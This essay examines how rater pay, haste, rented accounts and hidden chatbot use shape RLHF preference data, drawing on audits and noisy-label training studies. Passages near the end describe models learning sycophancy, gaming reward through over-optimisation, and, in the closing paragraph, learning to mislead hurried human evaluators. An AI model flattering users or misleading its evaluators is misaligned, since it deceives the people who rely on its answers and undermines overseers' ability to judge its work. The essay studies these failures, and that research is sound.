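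Scale advised supervisors to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program that tries to detect text from ChatGPT. In memos, it also told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a ban removes honest raters along with spammers and changes whose judgments the model learns from. Scale also had trouble telling honest individuals from cheaters. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which relays a report by Business Insider, describes spreadsheets that marked workers as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating" and listed some as "mistakenly banned".

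### Rented accounts

Vendors pay according to where a rater lives, so an American or European account is worth money to someone in a poorer country. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed as buyers and sellers in the Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade such accounts. One of them posed as a Spanish resident. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for this reporter's details and began using them to open an Outlier account. He used a residential proxy, a service that makes a user seem to be connecting from an ordinary home in another country. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification.

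They then tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller asked for $70, then another $30, then $50 more. They paid the first $100 and never got the account. When they offered 40% of an account's earnings to anyone who would do the work, six people in Kenya got in touch. One said that a Canadian account owner was already giving him half.

If an account pays $35 an hour, a 40% share gives the person doing the work $14 an hour and leaves the owner $21. Someone who buys the account for $100 keeps the full $35 and would earn back the price in three hours. Dismissal is then little threat to a careless rater, who can buy another account.

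But the rater with the Canadian account thought that poor work was what got accounts suspended, which gives someone renting an account some reason to be careful. A Kenyan chemist may also do better work than the Canadian whose name is on the account. Account renting more clearly harms the lab's knowledge of who its raters are. Records of where raters live, such as the figures for NVIDIA's general prompts, are only as reliable as the vendor's identity checks, so a lab that wants British opinions on which words are offensive may be getting Kenyan ones.

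Scale's restrictions may have increased demand for these accounts. Remotasks ran a large operation in Kenya until it closed there in March 2024, which left many experienced raters without legitimate access to the work. One trader told the reporters that Outlier had since blocked 40 of his accounts. The reporters' evidence is mostly such claims and screenshots from people who were trying to make a sale, so it shows that a market exists but can't be used to estimate what share of Outlier's labels comes from it.

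Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification and investigates suspicious accounts. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in European countries about Outlier's identity checks and monitoring of workers. Scale rejected the allegations the next day, and regulators have not found any wrongdoing.

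### Working for "the client"

Even an honest rater with a genuine account often doesn't know what the work is for. Mercor's managers refer to the lab only as "the client". Outlier gives projects names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and one of its raters told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier strictly forbids raters to discuss which company might be behind a project.

Ernest, a former tutor described in Dzieza's article, marks to the millisecond when people start and stop speaking in recorded conversations. He assumes he is helping a chatbot hold more natural conversations, but he isn't sure. The purpose affects how he should treat a listener's "huh", which a chatbot learning when to stop talking should probably ignore but a transcription program should record. If the instructions don't settle the question, a rater can only copy whatever reviewers have accepted before.

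Secrecy has some advantages for data quality. Raters who knew that OpenAI was paying might favour answers that sounded like ChatGPT, and raters who can't compare notes are less likely to settle on the same shortcut. But Coyne's extension model requires raters to judge as the designers would, which they can hardly do without knowing who the designers are or what they want. Chris said that raters at Mercor who asked for guidance might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and an instruction to use their own judgment, and they could still lose the job if they judged badly.

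Researchers were studying how annotation companies deal with such doubts well before ChatGPT. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, that labelled images for computer vision. They found that annotators' own opinions mattered less than researchers had assumed, because clients and managers imposed the categories and everyone treated this as normal. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Whose AI Dream?* after interviewing annotators, industry experts and AI developers in India.

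For *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) read 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews about data work in Venezuela and Argentina. The documents conveyed the clients' view of the world. Workers who depended on the income followed the instructions, and performance metrics left them little room to interpret the data differently.

In these studies, financial pressure makes raters obedient rather than careless. Their obedience reduces random label error and raises the agreement rate. This is good quality control if the client's categories are sound, but if the categories are mistaken, the company's metrics still look excellent while raters repeat the mistake throughout the dataset.

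Raters in the newer accounts have more influence over the standard they apply. An image annotator in 2020 applied somebody else's categories, whereas a lawyer at Mercor may write the rubric that defines good legal work, which is closer to Coyne's evidence model. Raters are still under pressure to conform, because other people grade their rubrics, but it is less clear what they should conform to. Lawyers, designers and scientists all complained to Dzieza about contradictory instructions from young managers with little experience.

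Labs also often want rubrics only for requests that their models fail. A rater with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four a week, but by late 2025 he managed one at best, because the models kept finding the right papers. He accepted the lower output, but a rater under more pressure could make a model fail by adding a criterion that no sensible user would care about. The task would still count as difficult, and training on it would reward the model for fussiness.

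### Raters who use chatbots

Data companies strictly forbid raters to use AI, because they are selling human expertise. Their employees told Dzieza that keeping it out was a constant battle. Some datasets openly allow AI help, as Skywork-Reward-V2 did, so people who use the data can take that into account. Secret use is harder to account for, and vendors have not published figures on how common it is.

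The available estimates of AI use come from academic studies that pay crowdworkers to do short tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% of them had used a language model. In a later study with other colleagues, they found a rate of around 30%, which fell by about half when they asked workers not to use AI and made it harder to do so, for example by blocking copy and paste.

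Asking researchers whether they have ever noticed undisclosed AI use would reveal little about how common it is. If 2% of participants use AI and a researcher notices half of these cases, someone who has studied 60 people has a 45% chance of having noticed at least one. So if 45% of researchers reported a case, AI use could be rare, or it could be much more common but mostly missed.

Estimates of undisclosed AI use from research crowdsourcing may be too high or too low for vendor projects. Vendors pay experts far more than the usual rate for a small online task, watch their screens and dismiss people they suspect. But they also ask for hours of writing against a deadline, and a chatbot can save much more time on writing a rubric than on choosing between two short answers. Undisclosed use is therefore probably more common in written work, including the explanations that some labs require as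 proof of careful reading.

When raters ask a chatbot which answer is better, their errors are unlikely to be random, since AI reviewers seem to prefer AI-generated writing, as Dzieza notes in an article on scientific publishing. Suppose careful raters are evenly split between a plain answer and one that reads like typical chatbot prose, while a chatbot picks the chatbot prose 80% of the time. If one rater in five secretly lets a chatbot decide, the chatbot prose wins 56% of comparisons. This gives it a small reward advantage of 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry formula.

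## Audits of preference datasets: are the errors random or one-sided?

Raters' accounts can explain why people hurry, but researchers have to examine the labels to see how hurrying affects them. For this they mostly use public datasets, which tend to come from research projects and open websites rather than from a lab's contract with a vendor. In these datasets, random error should show up as raters contradicting themselves, and systematic bias as some kind of answer winning more often than its quality justifies.

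### Raters who contradict themselves

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters do the same, and looks for evidence in two datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, most of them borderline, from 0 for harmless to 100 for extremely harmful.

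Some PRISM participants happened to score the same answer from the same model more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant's scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points, and sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | Why the score changed | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference to report | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
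| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot, with different considerations in mind each time | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstood the task or wasn't reading | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater had a real but unsettled view | An answer agreeing with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

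Each type needs a different remedy. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard or downweight non-attitudes, ask more carefully where people construct their preferences, fix the task or screen raters where there are artifacts, and train on the genuine preferences. A bonus or a longer deadline could reduce the artifacts, but some of the noise in purchased labels would remain however well the lab paid, because raters can't report a preference they don't have.

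The table covers only contradictions, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on the researchers' opinion of whether anyone could care about the content, so they unsurprisingly classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. Some of these contradictions may simply reflect the other answers shown, because PRISM participants scored up to four opening answers together. The same greeting might deserve 100 next to three refusals and 50 next to three warmer greetings. A lab that trains on comparisons uses only the order of the answers, which could be sensible both times.

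A broader count has a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues report that scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 (20%) of 683 near-duplicate pairs from PRISM. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had exactly the same prompt and answer. In the other 71, raters may have noticed a difference.

### Why the direction matters more than the amount

PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words and found three pairs. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

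Two of these pairs show how similar amounts of inconsistency can have very different effects:

| Request | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Raters erred in both directions on the app, so their errors nearly cancelled, but the second wording of the reactor request lowered the average by 15 points. The two reactor requests may not have been quite equivalent, since maximising power sounds more like a legitimate aim. Still, a lab couldn't remove the difference by hiring more raters from the same pool. Even a shared upward shift of 5 points would push a prompt that should average 48 over a cut-off of 50.

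Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters lean in one direction. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. According to the paper, removing the highly inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by the same 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

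The paper's own appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6. To get verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Using only the more consistent raters flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, which is still a lot for data that teaches a model what to refuse. Using only the less consistent raters flipped it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, though no lab would apply both filters at once.

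More seriously, the ratio may not measure inconsistency. Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to vary in harm, so prompts on the same theme should get different scores. Suppose one rater gives 90 to all five prompts about self-harm, while another gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the requests become more dangerous. The first rater averages 90 with a variance of zero, which looks perfectly consistent. The second averages 50 with a variance of 800, but may well have read more carefully. Some of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from people who rate anything on a sensitive topic as harmful, and a lab that filtered by this ratio would keep them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

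The reactor prompts are therefore better evidence of a one-sided shift than the headline figures. They also show that an item's wording can cause the shift without commercial pressure.

### Length, formatting and confidence

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found that people noticed fewer factual errors in answers that sounded assertive. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, have since measured many traits like assertiveness in several datasets. They had an AI model decide which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, and compared its choices with people's. Their measure, strength, runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. If one answer in every pair has more of the trait, a strength of 0.16 means that people chose that answer 58% of the time.

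On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, the strength was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity, 0.11 for factual correctness, 0.10 for confidence and −0.05 for admitting uncertainty. Voters therefore rewarded sounding confident almost as much as being correct. However, confidence and correctness overlap, since a model that knows the answer has reason to sound confident, and an AI model's opinion of what is correct may be wrong.

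In another dataset, MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts judged each pair of answers. Experts chose the wordier answer roughly 65% of the time and non-experts roughly 69%, which corresponds to a preference strength of about 0.31 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts. If experts differ from other raters mainly in knowledge, a lab that pays for expertise removes only about a sixth of this preference for wordier answers.

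A lab could miss length bias if it only compared average lengths. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) audits, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and most pairs were close in length. The small difference in averages suggests a weak bias, but averages can hide a stronger one. For example, if the longer answer is chosen in nine of ten pairs, where it is 20 characters longer, and rejected in the other, where it is 180 characters longer, the average difference is zero.

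Length can be a proxy for useful detail, as it may have been in NVIDIA's data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated the two experimentally in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They first looked at 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used lists or similar structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They then had a language model rewrite answers to add length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

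On average, people slightly disliked the additions. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people but +0.36 for a strong reward model. People and reward models largely agreed in liking structure, but for the other features, the results suggest that a dataset can teach a bias that its raters don't hold. Skywork includes pairs that AI models generated or labelled, so human raters may not be responsible for all of its skews.

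Commercial pressure can't be the only source of these patterns, because they also appear in votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors, who are unpaid and have no quota. Commercial pressure could still make the patterns worse if hurried raters judge responses by their length.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, which made human feedback a likely cause. The newest measurements, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggest that the effect is real but smaller and less consistent than that account implies. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test set, the grader matched the majority of three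 human judges 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The remaining pairs were ties. Without them, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. So HH-RLHF's paid crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's unpaid visitors preferred the more agreeable answer equally often, at least when the answers differed.

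Much of this agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims by the user but only 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Chatbot Arena is more worrying because its gap for the same kind of invalid claim was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to these claims.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena may have asked about their own quarrels and enjoyed hearing that they were right, whereas crowdworkers have little reason to care about an invented quarrel. Consistent with this explanation, when more depended on the user's claim, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. But the datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues can't isolate the effect of who was judging.

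If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly prefer answers that agree with the user, but a model trained on those preferences may learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

### Who gets hired

Careful and consistent labels can still reflect the tastes of a narrow group. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency tests can't detect this. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and each can apply that meaning consistently to every pair.

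Raters must be affordable and able to read the prompts, which narrows the pool before labelling begins. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, argue that annotation work moves to countries with cheap labour, where people apply categories written by clients in richer countries. Their argument is theoretical and includes no measurements. Preference work in English can also go to richer countries. Most raters of NVIDIA's general prompts, for example, were in the United States, Britain or Canada.

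Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models in PRISM by participants' scores, then recalculated the ranking for each region. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. The topic mattered too. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when people could ask about anything.

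In a further test, Kirk and colleagues let groups of 100 Americans choose a model for everyone. When only men chose, the model suited the whole population less well than a representative group's choice. When only white participants chose, the average American was at least as satisfied as with a representative group's choice, but non-white participants were worse off, which a lab that looked only at average satisfaction would have missed.

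No choice of raters would have satisfied everybody. In the American sample, even the most popular model came first only 45% of the times it appeared. Participants usually saw four opening answers, so random picks would have put each model first about 25% of the time.

PluriHarms ratings also varied by rater. People who used social media more or had seen more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male and liberal participants gave lower ones. Li and colleagues found that such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the prompts. But a vendor may hire thousands of people by the same criteria, so their small differences from the public can all shift the ratings in the same direction. Labs that replace general crowdworkers with lawyers and scientists could unintentionally get slightly more permissive harm labels.

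If raters are meant to represent the public, as in Coyne's authority model, a lab with such a pool has hired the wrong people, and paying them more will not help.

### Strain that raters share

Working conditions could also shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over those that move on to practical advice. The stress might come from distressing prompts in the preference task or from earlier work moderating violent and abusive material.

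They describe the effect with a simple formula:

p̄ = p₀ + f·δ

Here p₀ is the probability that a rater prefers the comforting answer under normal conditions, f is the share of labels that raters give under strain, δ is how much strain changes that probability, and p̄ is the resulting share of votes for the comforting answer. If p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the comforting answer gets 53% of the votes, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a reward advantage of 0.12.

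Shared conditions would also make the lab overconfident. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 and the correlation between teammates' labels is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters (1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)). The 0.1 figure is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement of this correlation for preference raters.

The hypothesis leads to five predictions:

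- Raters' preference for validating answers grows with the amount of distressing content they have seen.
- The resulting style in models is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different rater populations under different conditions differ most on traumatic subjects.
- Affected models offer much more validation than redirection towards help or solutions.
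- When a prompt falls between a safety refusal and emotional support, affected models lean towards support.

Public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, not preference rating, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no results yet. Their planned audit would measure the style of models' answers to 200 prompts, starting with three training stages of the open model Tulu 3. The Tulu 3 pilot would test whether the measurements work, but it couldn't show that strain caused any differences, because a company may also make its model warm on purpose. Only the first prediction concerns raters directly, and testing it requires records that vendors keep private.

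The same formula would apply to haste. If f is the share of labels that raters give under a tight deadline and δ is the extra chance that a hurried rater picks the longer answer, the deadline adds a bias of f·δ. Nobody outside the industry knows either number.

### A comparison that could show the cause

A public preference dataset typically contains the prompts, the answers and the choices, often with timestamps and sometimes with rater identities. It rarely includes pay, time limits, workload or the vendor's name. PRISM does report pay, but all participants earned £9 an hour. NVIDIA named its two vendors, but they worked on different prompts. Audits can therefore show that labels favour long or agreeable answers, but they can seldom show whether the labels would have differed under another contract.

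An experiment could answer that question. A vendor would recruit raters on the same terms and randomly assign half to hourly pay with no time limit and half to pay per accepted item with a timer. Both groups would judge the same pairs of answers, which would differ in known ways, such as a concise answer against a padded version of it, a correct but cautious answer against a confident false one, or a polite correction against agreement with a mistake. The vendor would repeat some pairs later to measure how often raters contradicted themselves.

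A lab could afford such an experiment. It would need about 4,400 independent labels per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 53% in how often raters choose the padded answer. Labels from the same person tend to be similar, so the real number is higher. If each rater gave 50 labels with a correlation of 0.05 between them, each group would need about 15,000 labels from 300 people. The total of 30,000 is roughly a quarter of the labels behind NVIDIA's released set.

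Randomly assigning contracts after recruitment would isolate the effect of the contract on how people work. To learn how the contract affects who applies, the vendor could advertise the two contracts separately and have both sets of recruits judge the same pairs.

If the timed raters contradicted themselves more than the other group but chose padded, overconfident or flattering answers no more often, the lab could compensate for their haste by buying more labels. If they chose such answers more often, the contract would be biasing the data. If both groups chose them equally often, changing the contract would not help, and the lab would have to change its instructions or the people it hires.

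## Training experiments: which labelling errors reach the model

Researchers can rarely see how commercial raters made their mistakes, but they can add errors to a dataset, train a model on it and measure the effect. Most of these experiments flip labels at random, so they test the kind of error that a lab can overcome by buying more labels. Fewer examine errors that are biased in one direction.

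### Flipping labels at random

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a large reward model as a simulated rater and treated its preferences as correct. A smaller language model wrote replies to users and summaries of Reddit posts. The simulated rater compared them, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of its verdicts. They then trained the smaller model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured success by the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's answer beat the untrained model's.

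Up to an error rate of about 30%, each additional 10 points of labelling error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did slight harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

Gao and colleagues put the error rate in real preference data at 20–40%, which would place some datasets close to the steep part of the curve. But they count any disagreement with a reference label, such as an expert's, as an error, and some of those must be differences of opinion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5–20% as the usual range.

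Gao and colleagues also tried throwing out pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. This did not help when labels were flipped at random, because such errors are as common among clear pairs as among close ones. It helped when the errors fell mostly on close pairs, as real raters' errors probably do, even though the filter removed over half the data. But the filter used the same reward model that defined the right answers, so a real lab should expect less benefit. Another common defence, a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model, generally didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

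### What a better loss function recovers

A loss function measures how badly a model's predictions fit the labels, and training tries to make it small. If a lab knows roughly how many labels are wrong, it can build that into the loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, start from the probability that a label favours answer A:

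P(label favours A) = (1 − η)·p + η·(1 − p)

Here p is the true probability that raters prefer A, and η is the share of labels that random error flips. With p = 0.8 and η = 0.2, this gives the 68% of the earlier example. Ordinary training fits the 68%, while the corrected loss works backwards to the 80%. For a single pair it is

L = −log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η)

and Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. With a = 0 this is the ordinary loss. The two differ most when the model already scores the rejected answer far higher. Ordinary training then pushes hardest to change the scores, while the corrected loss hardly pushes at all, on the assumption that the label is probably wrong.

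Wang and colleagues trained reward models from two small language models on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, flipping 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels on top of whatever errors were already there. Each reward model picked the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 judged whether its pick beat the starting model's default answer. These are the average win rates over the four combinations of model and dataset:

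| Training method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| Label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Earlier noise correction | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| New corrected loss | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, barely helped here. The earlier correction subtracts the part of the ordinary loss that flipped labels are expected to contribute, then divides by 1 − 2η, where η is the error rate. This divisor approaches zero as η approaches a half, so small misfits become very large at high error rates. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss recovered more than half of the lost performance.

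Inventors of such methods usually run the comparisons themselves, and the results vary. In the tests for *ROPO* (2024), flipping 20% of labels lowered DPO's win rate by as much as 14.4 points and the new method's by at most 2.4, while label smoothing again gave no reliable benefit. The method in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) seems only slightly more robust than label smoothing. With 40% of labels flipped, its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, against 8.2 for label smoothing. It remained more accurate mainly because it was already more accurate before any labels were flipped.

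All these corrections assume that errors are equally likely in either direction, and they can make the bias worse if that is false. In the pool where 30% of raters always pick the longer answer, the longer answer wins 58% of comparisons, although most careful raters prefer the shorter one. Correcting for random flips treats careful raters' votes for the shorter answer as noise. With a 20% flip rate, the corrected labels imply that 63% of raters prefer the longer answer. With a 40% rate, they imply 90%, and the reward gap in favour of length grows from 0.32 without correction to 2.20.

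Correcting for flipped labels can also erase honest disagreement. If every label is sincere and 60% of raters prefer the shorter answer, a correction that assumes 40% of labels are flipped trains the model as if everyone preferred it. Wang and colleagues advise setting the assumed error rate high when the true rate is unknown. Their proof that this is safe assumes that each pair has one right answer, which is often untrue of the preferences labs pay for.

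### Damage that accuracy hides

A lab may not notice random labelling errors even when they are common. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after flipping up to half the labels. With 10% flipped, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but its ranking reversed on 11% of pairs.

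As Wu flipped more labels, the average reward gap between better and worse answers shrank faster than accuracy fell. The gap halved with 16% of the labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. A lab can compensate for a smaller gap by training harder on the rewards. The larger model's greater tolerance for flipped labels may be good news for labs, whose models are far larger still, but two models of different designs are weak evidence about the effect of size.

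Wu found that the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 for a model trained on the original labels and 0.39 for one trained on pure noise. Random error could therefore produce a bias towards length even if no rater favoured long answers, because a model that can't learn anything useful from the labels relies on superficial features. I would want to see this result repeated before relying on it, because the two figures seem to come from different measures of correlation and real labels are never pure noise.

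The effect of labelling errors also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest reward gaps or those with the largest. Reversing the smallest-gap pairs changed the smaller model's ranking of 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as pure noise did (44%), while reversing the largest-gap pairs changed 23%.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that mistakes concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than the same number spread evenly. Their simulated raters guessed almost at random on the closest pairs, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which made those labels consistently wrong. A tired rater who guesses on hard pairs is more like Gao's raters, while one who picks the longer answer makes errors more like Wu's, at least when the shorter answer is better.

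### How training amplifies a small preference

Reinforcement learning can turn a mild preference among raters into something a model does nearly every time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief that the user shows in a prompt.

The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises distance from the starting model. Its exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the lab trains, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If g is 1 for answers that agree with the user and 0 for the rest, the share of agreeing answers changes by

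Cov(g, exp(βr)) / E[exp(βr)]

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's own answers. Agreement becomes more common if it tends to go together with high reward among those answers, and less common if it goes with low reward. Nothing in the formula is specific to sycophancy, so it applies equally to length, confidence or bullet points.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections another, each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. Agreement rises from 30% to 39% when β is 1, to 76% when β is 5, and to 96% when β is 10. The same 60–40 split among raters can therefore make the model agree almost every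 time, without any additional labelling errors.

The result also depends on the starting model. With the same rewards and a β of 5, a model that initially agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%. A model that is confident in its facts produces few agreeable answers for training to reinforce.

Even when most raters prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward does not always favour agreement, because strong preferences on a few pairs can outweigh mild preferences on many. Under weak training, the effect depends on the average gap in log-odds between agreeing and correcting answers. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is dangerous, the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. Under stronger training, a handful of agreeing answers with exceptionally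 high rewards can dominate and reverse the direction of change.

To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The team then had a reward model pick the best answer from increasingly large sets. As the sets grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased on the rest.

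So on most prompts these reward models pushed towards the truth, which makes the paper's title a little too general. But a version of the model that had been through full reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version before it. The experiment starts with finished reward models, so it confirms how a bias in them spreads but doesn't show whether raters introduced it. The theory also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy tends to increase with model size, so larger models, which may be less affected by random errors, could be more affected by this bias.

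They derive a remedy that subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the bias toward agreement and leaves agreement at 30%. To apply it, the lab needs a program that can recognise both agreement and falsehood, and a model trained against that program may learn to agree in ways the program doesn't detect. The larger difficulty for a buyer of labels is that someone has to suspect the bias before anyone can correct for it.

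### When harder training makes answers worse

Reward over-optimisation occurs when a model's reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace the standard account to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that training hard enough against an imperfect reward model lowers true performance. Rafailov and colleagues later found related effects in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model.

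A model can learn to write overlong answers even if every label is right. Suppose the true quality of an answer is 4L − L², where L is its length in hundreds of words. Quality rises up to 200 words, then falls, and returns to zero at 400. If every answer in the dataset is under 200 words, careful raters will correctly prefer the longer one, and the reward model will learn that longer is better. Training then pushes the model past 200 words, where no rater has judged an answer. Overlong answers are therefore weak evidence that the raters were lazy.

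In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained a model on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Its answers became longer and worse.

Wu ran a milder test, in which a language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and reward models trained on flipped labels picked the best. A model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. With half the labels flipped, choosing from 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, but the flawed model's own scores still went up. The highest of 64 random numbers from a bell curve lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so the reward would rise even if it were unrelated to the quality of the answers.

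Over-optimisation gives labs a good reason to keep buying comparisons between their newest models' answers. Raters who see 400-word answers can reject them as too long, and the next reward model will learn that limit on length. But this corrects only faults that raters can spot in the time they have.

### An experiment with hurried evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to this problem. The researchers tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at persuading people that it is.

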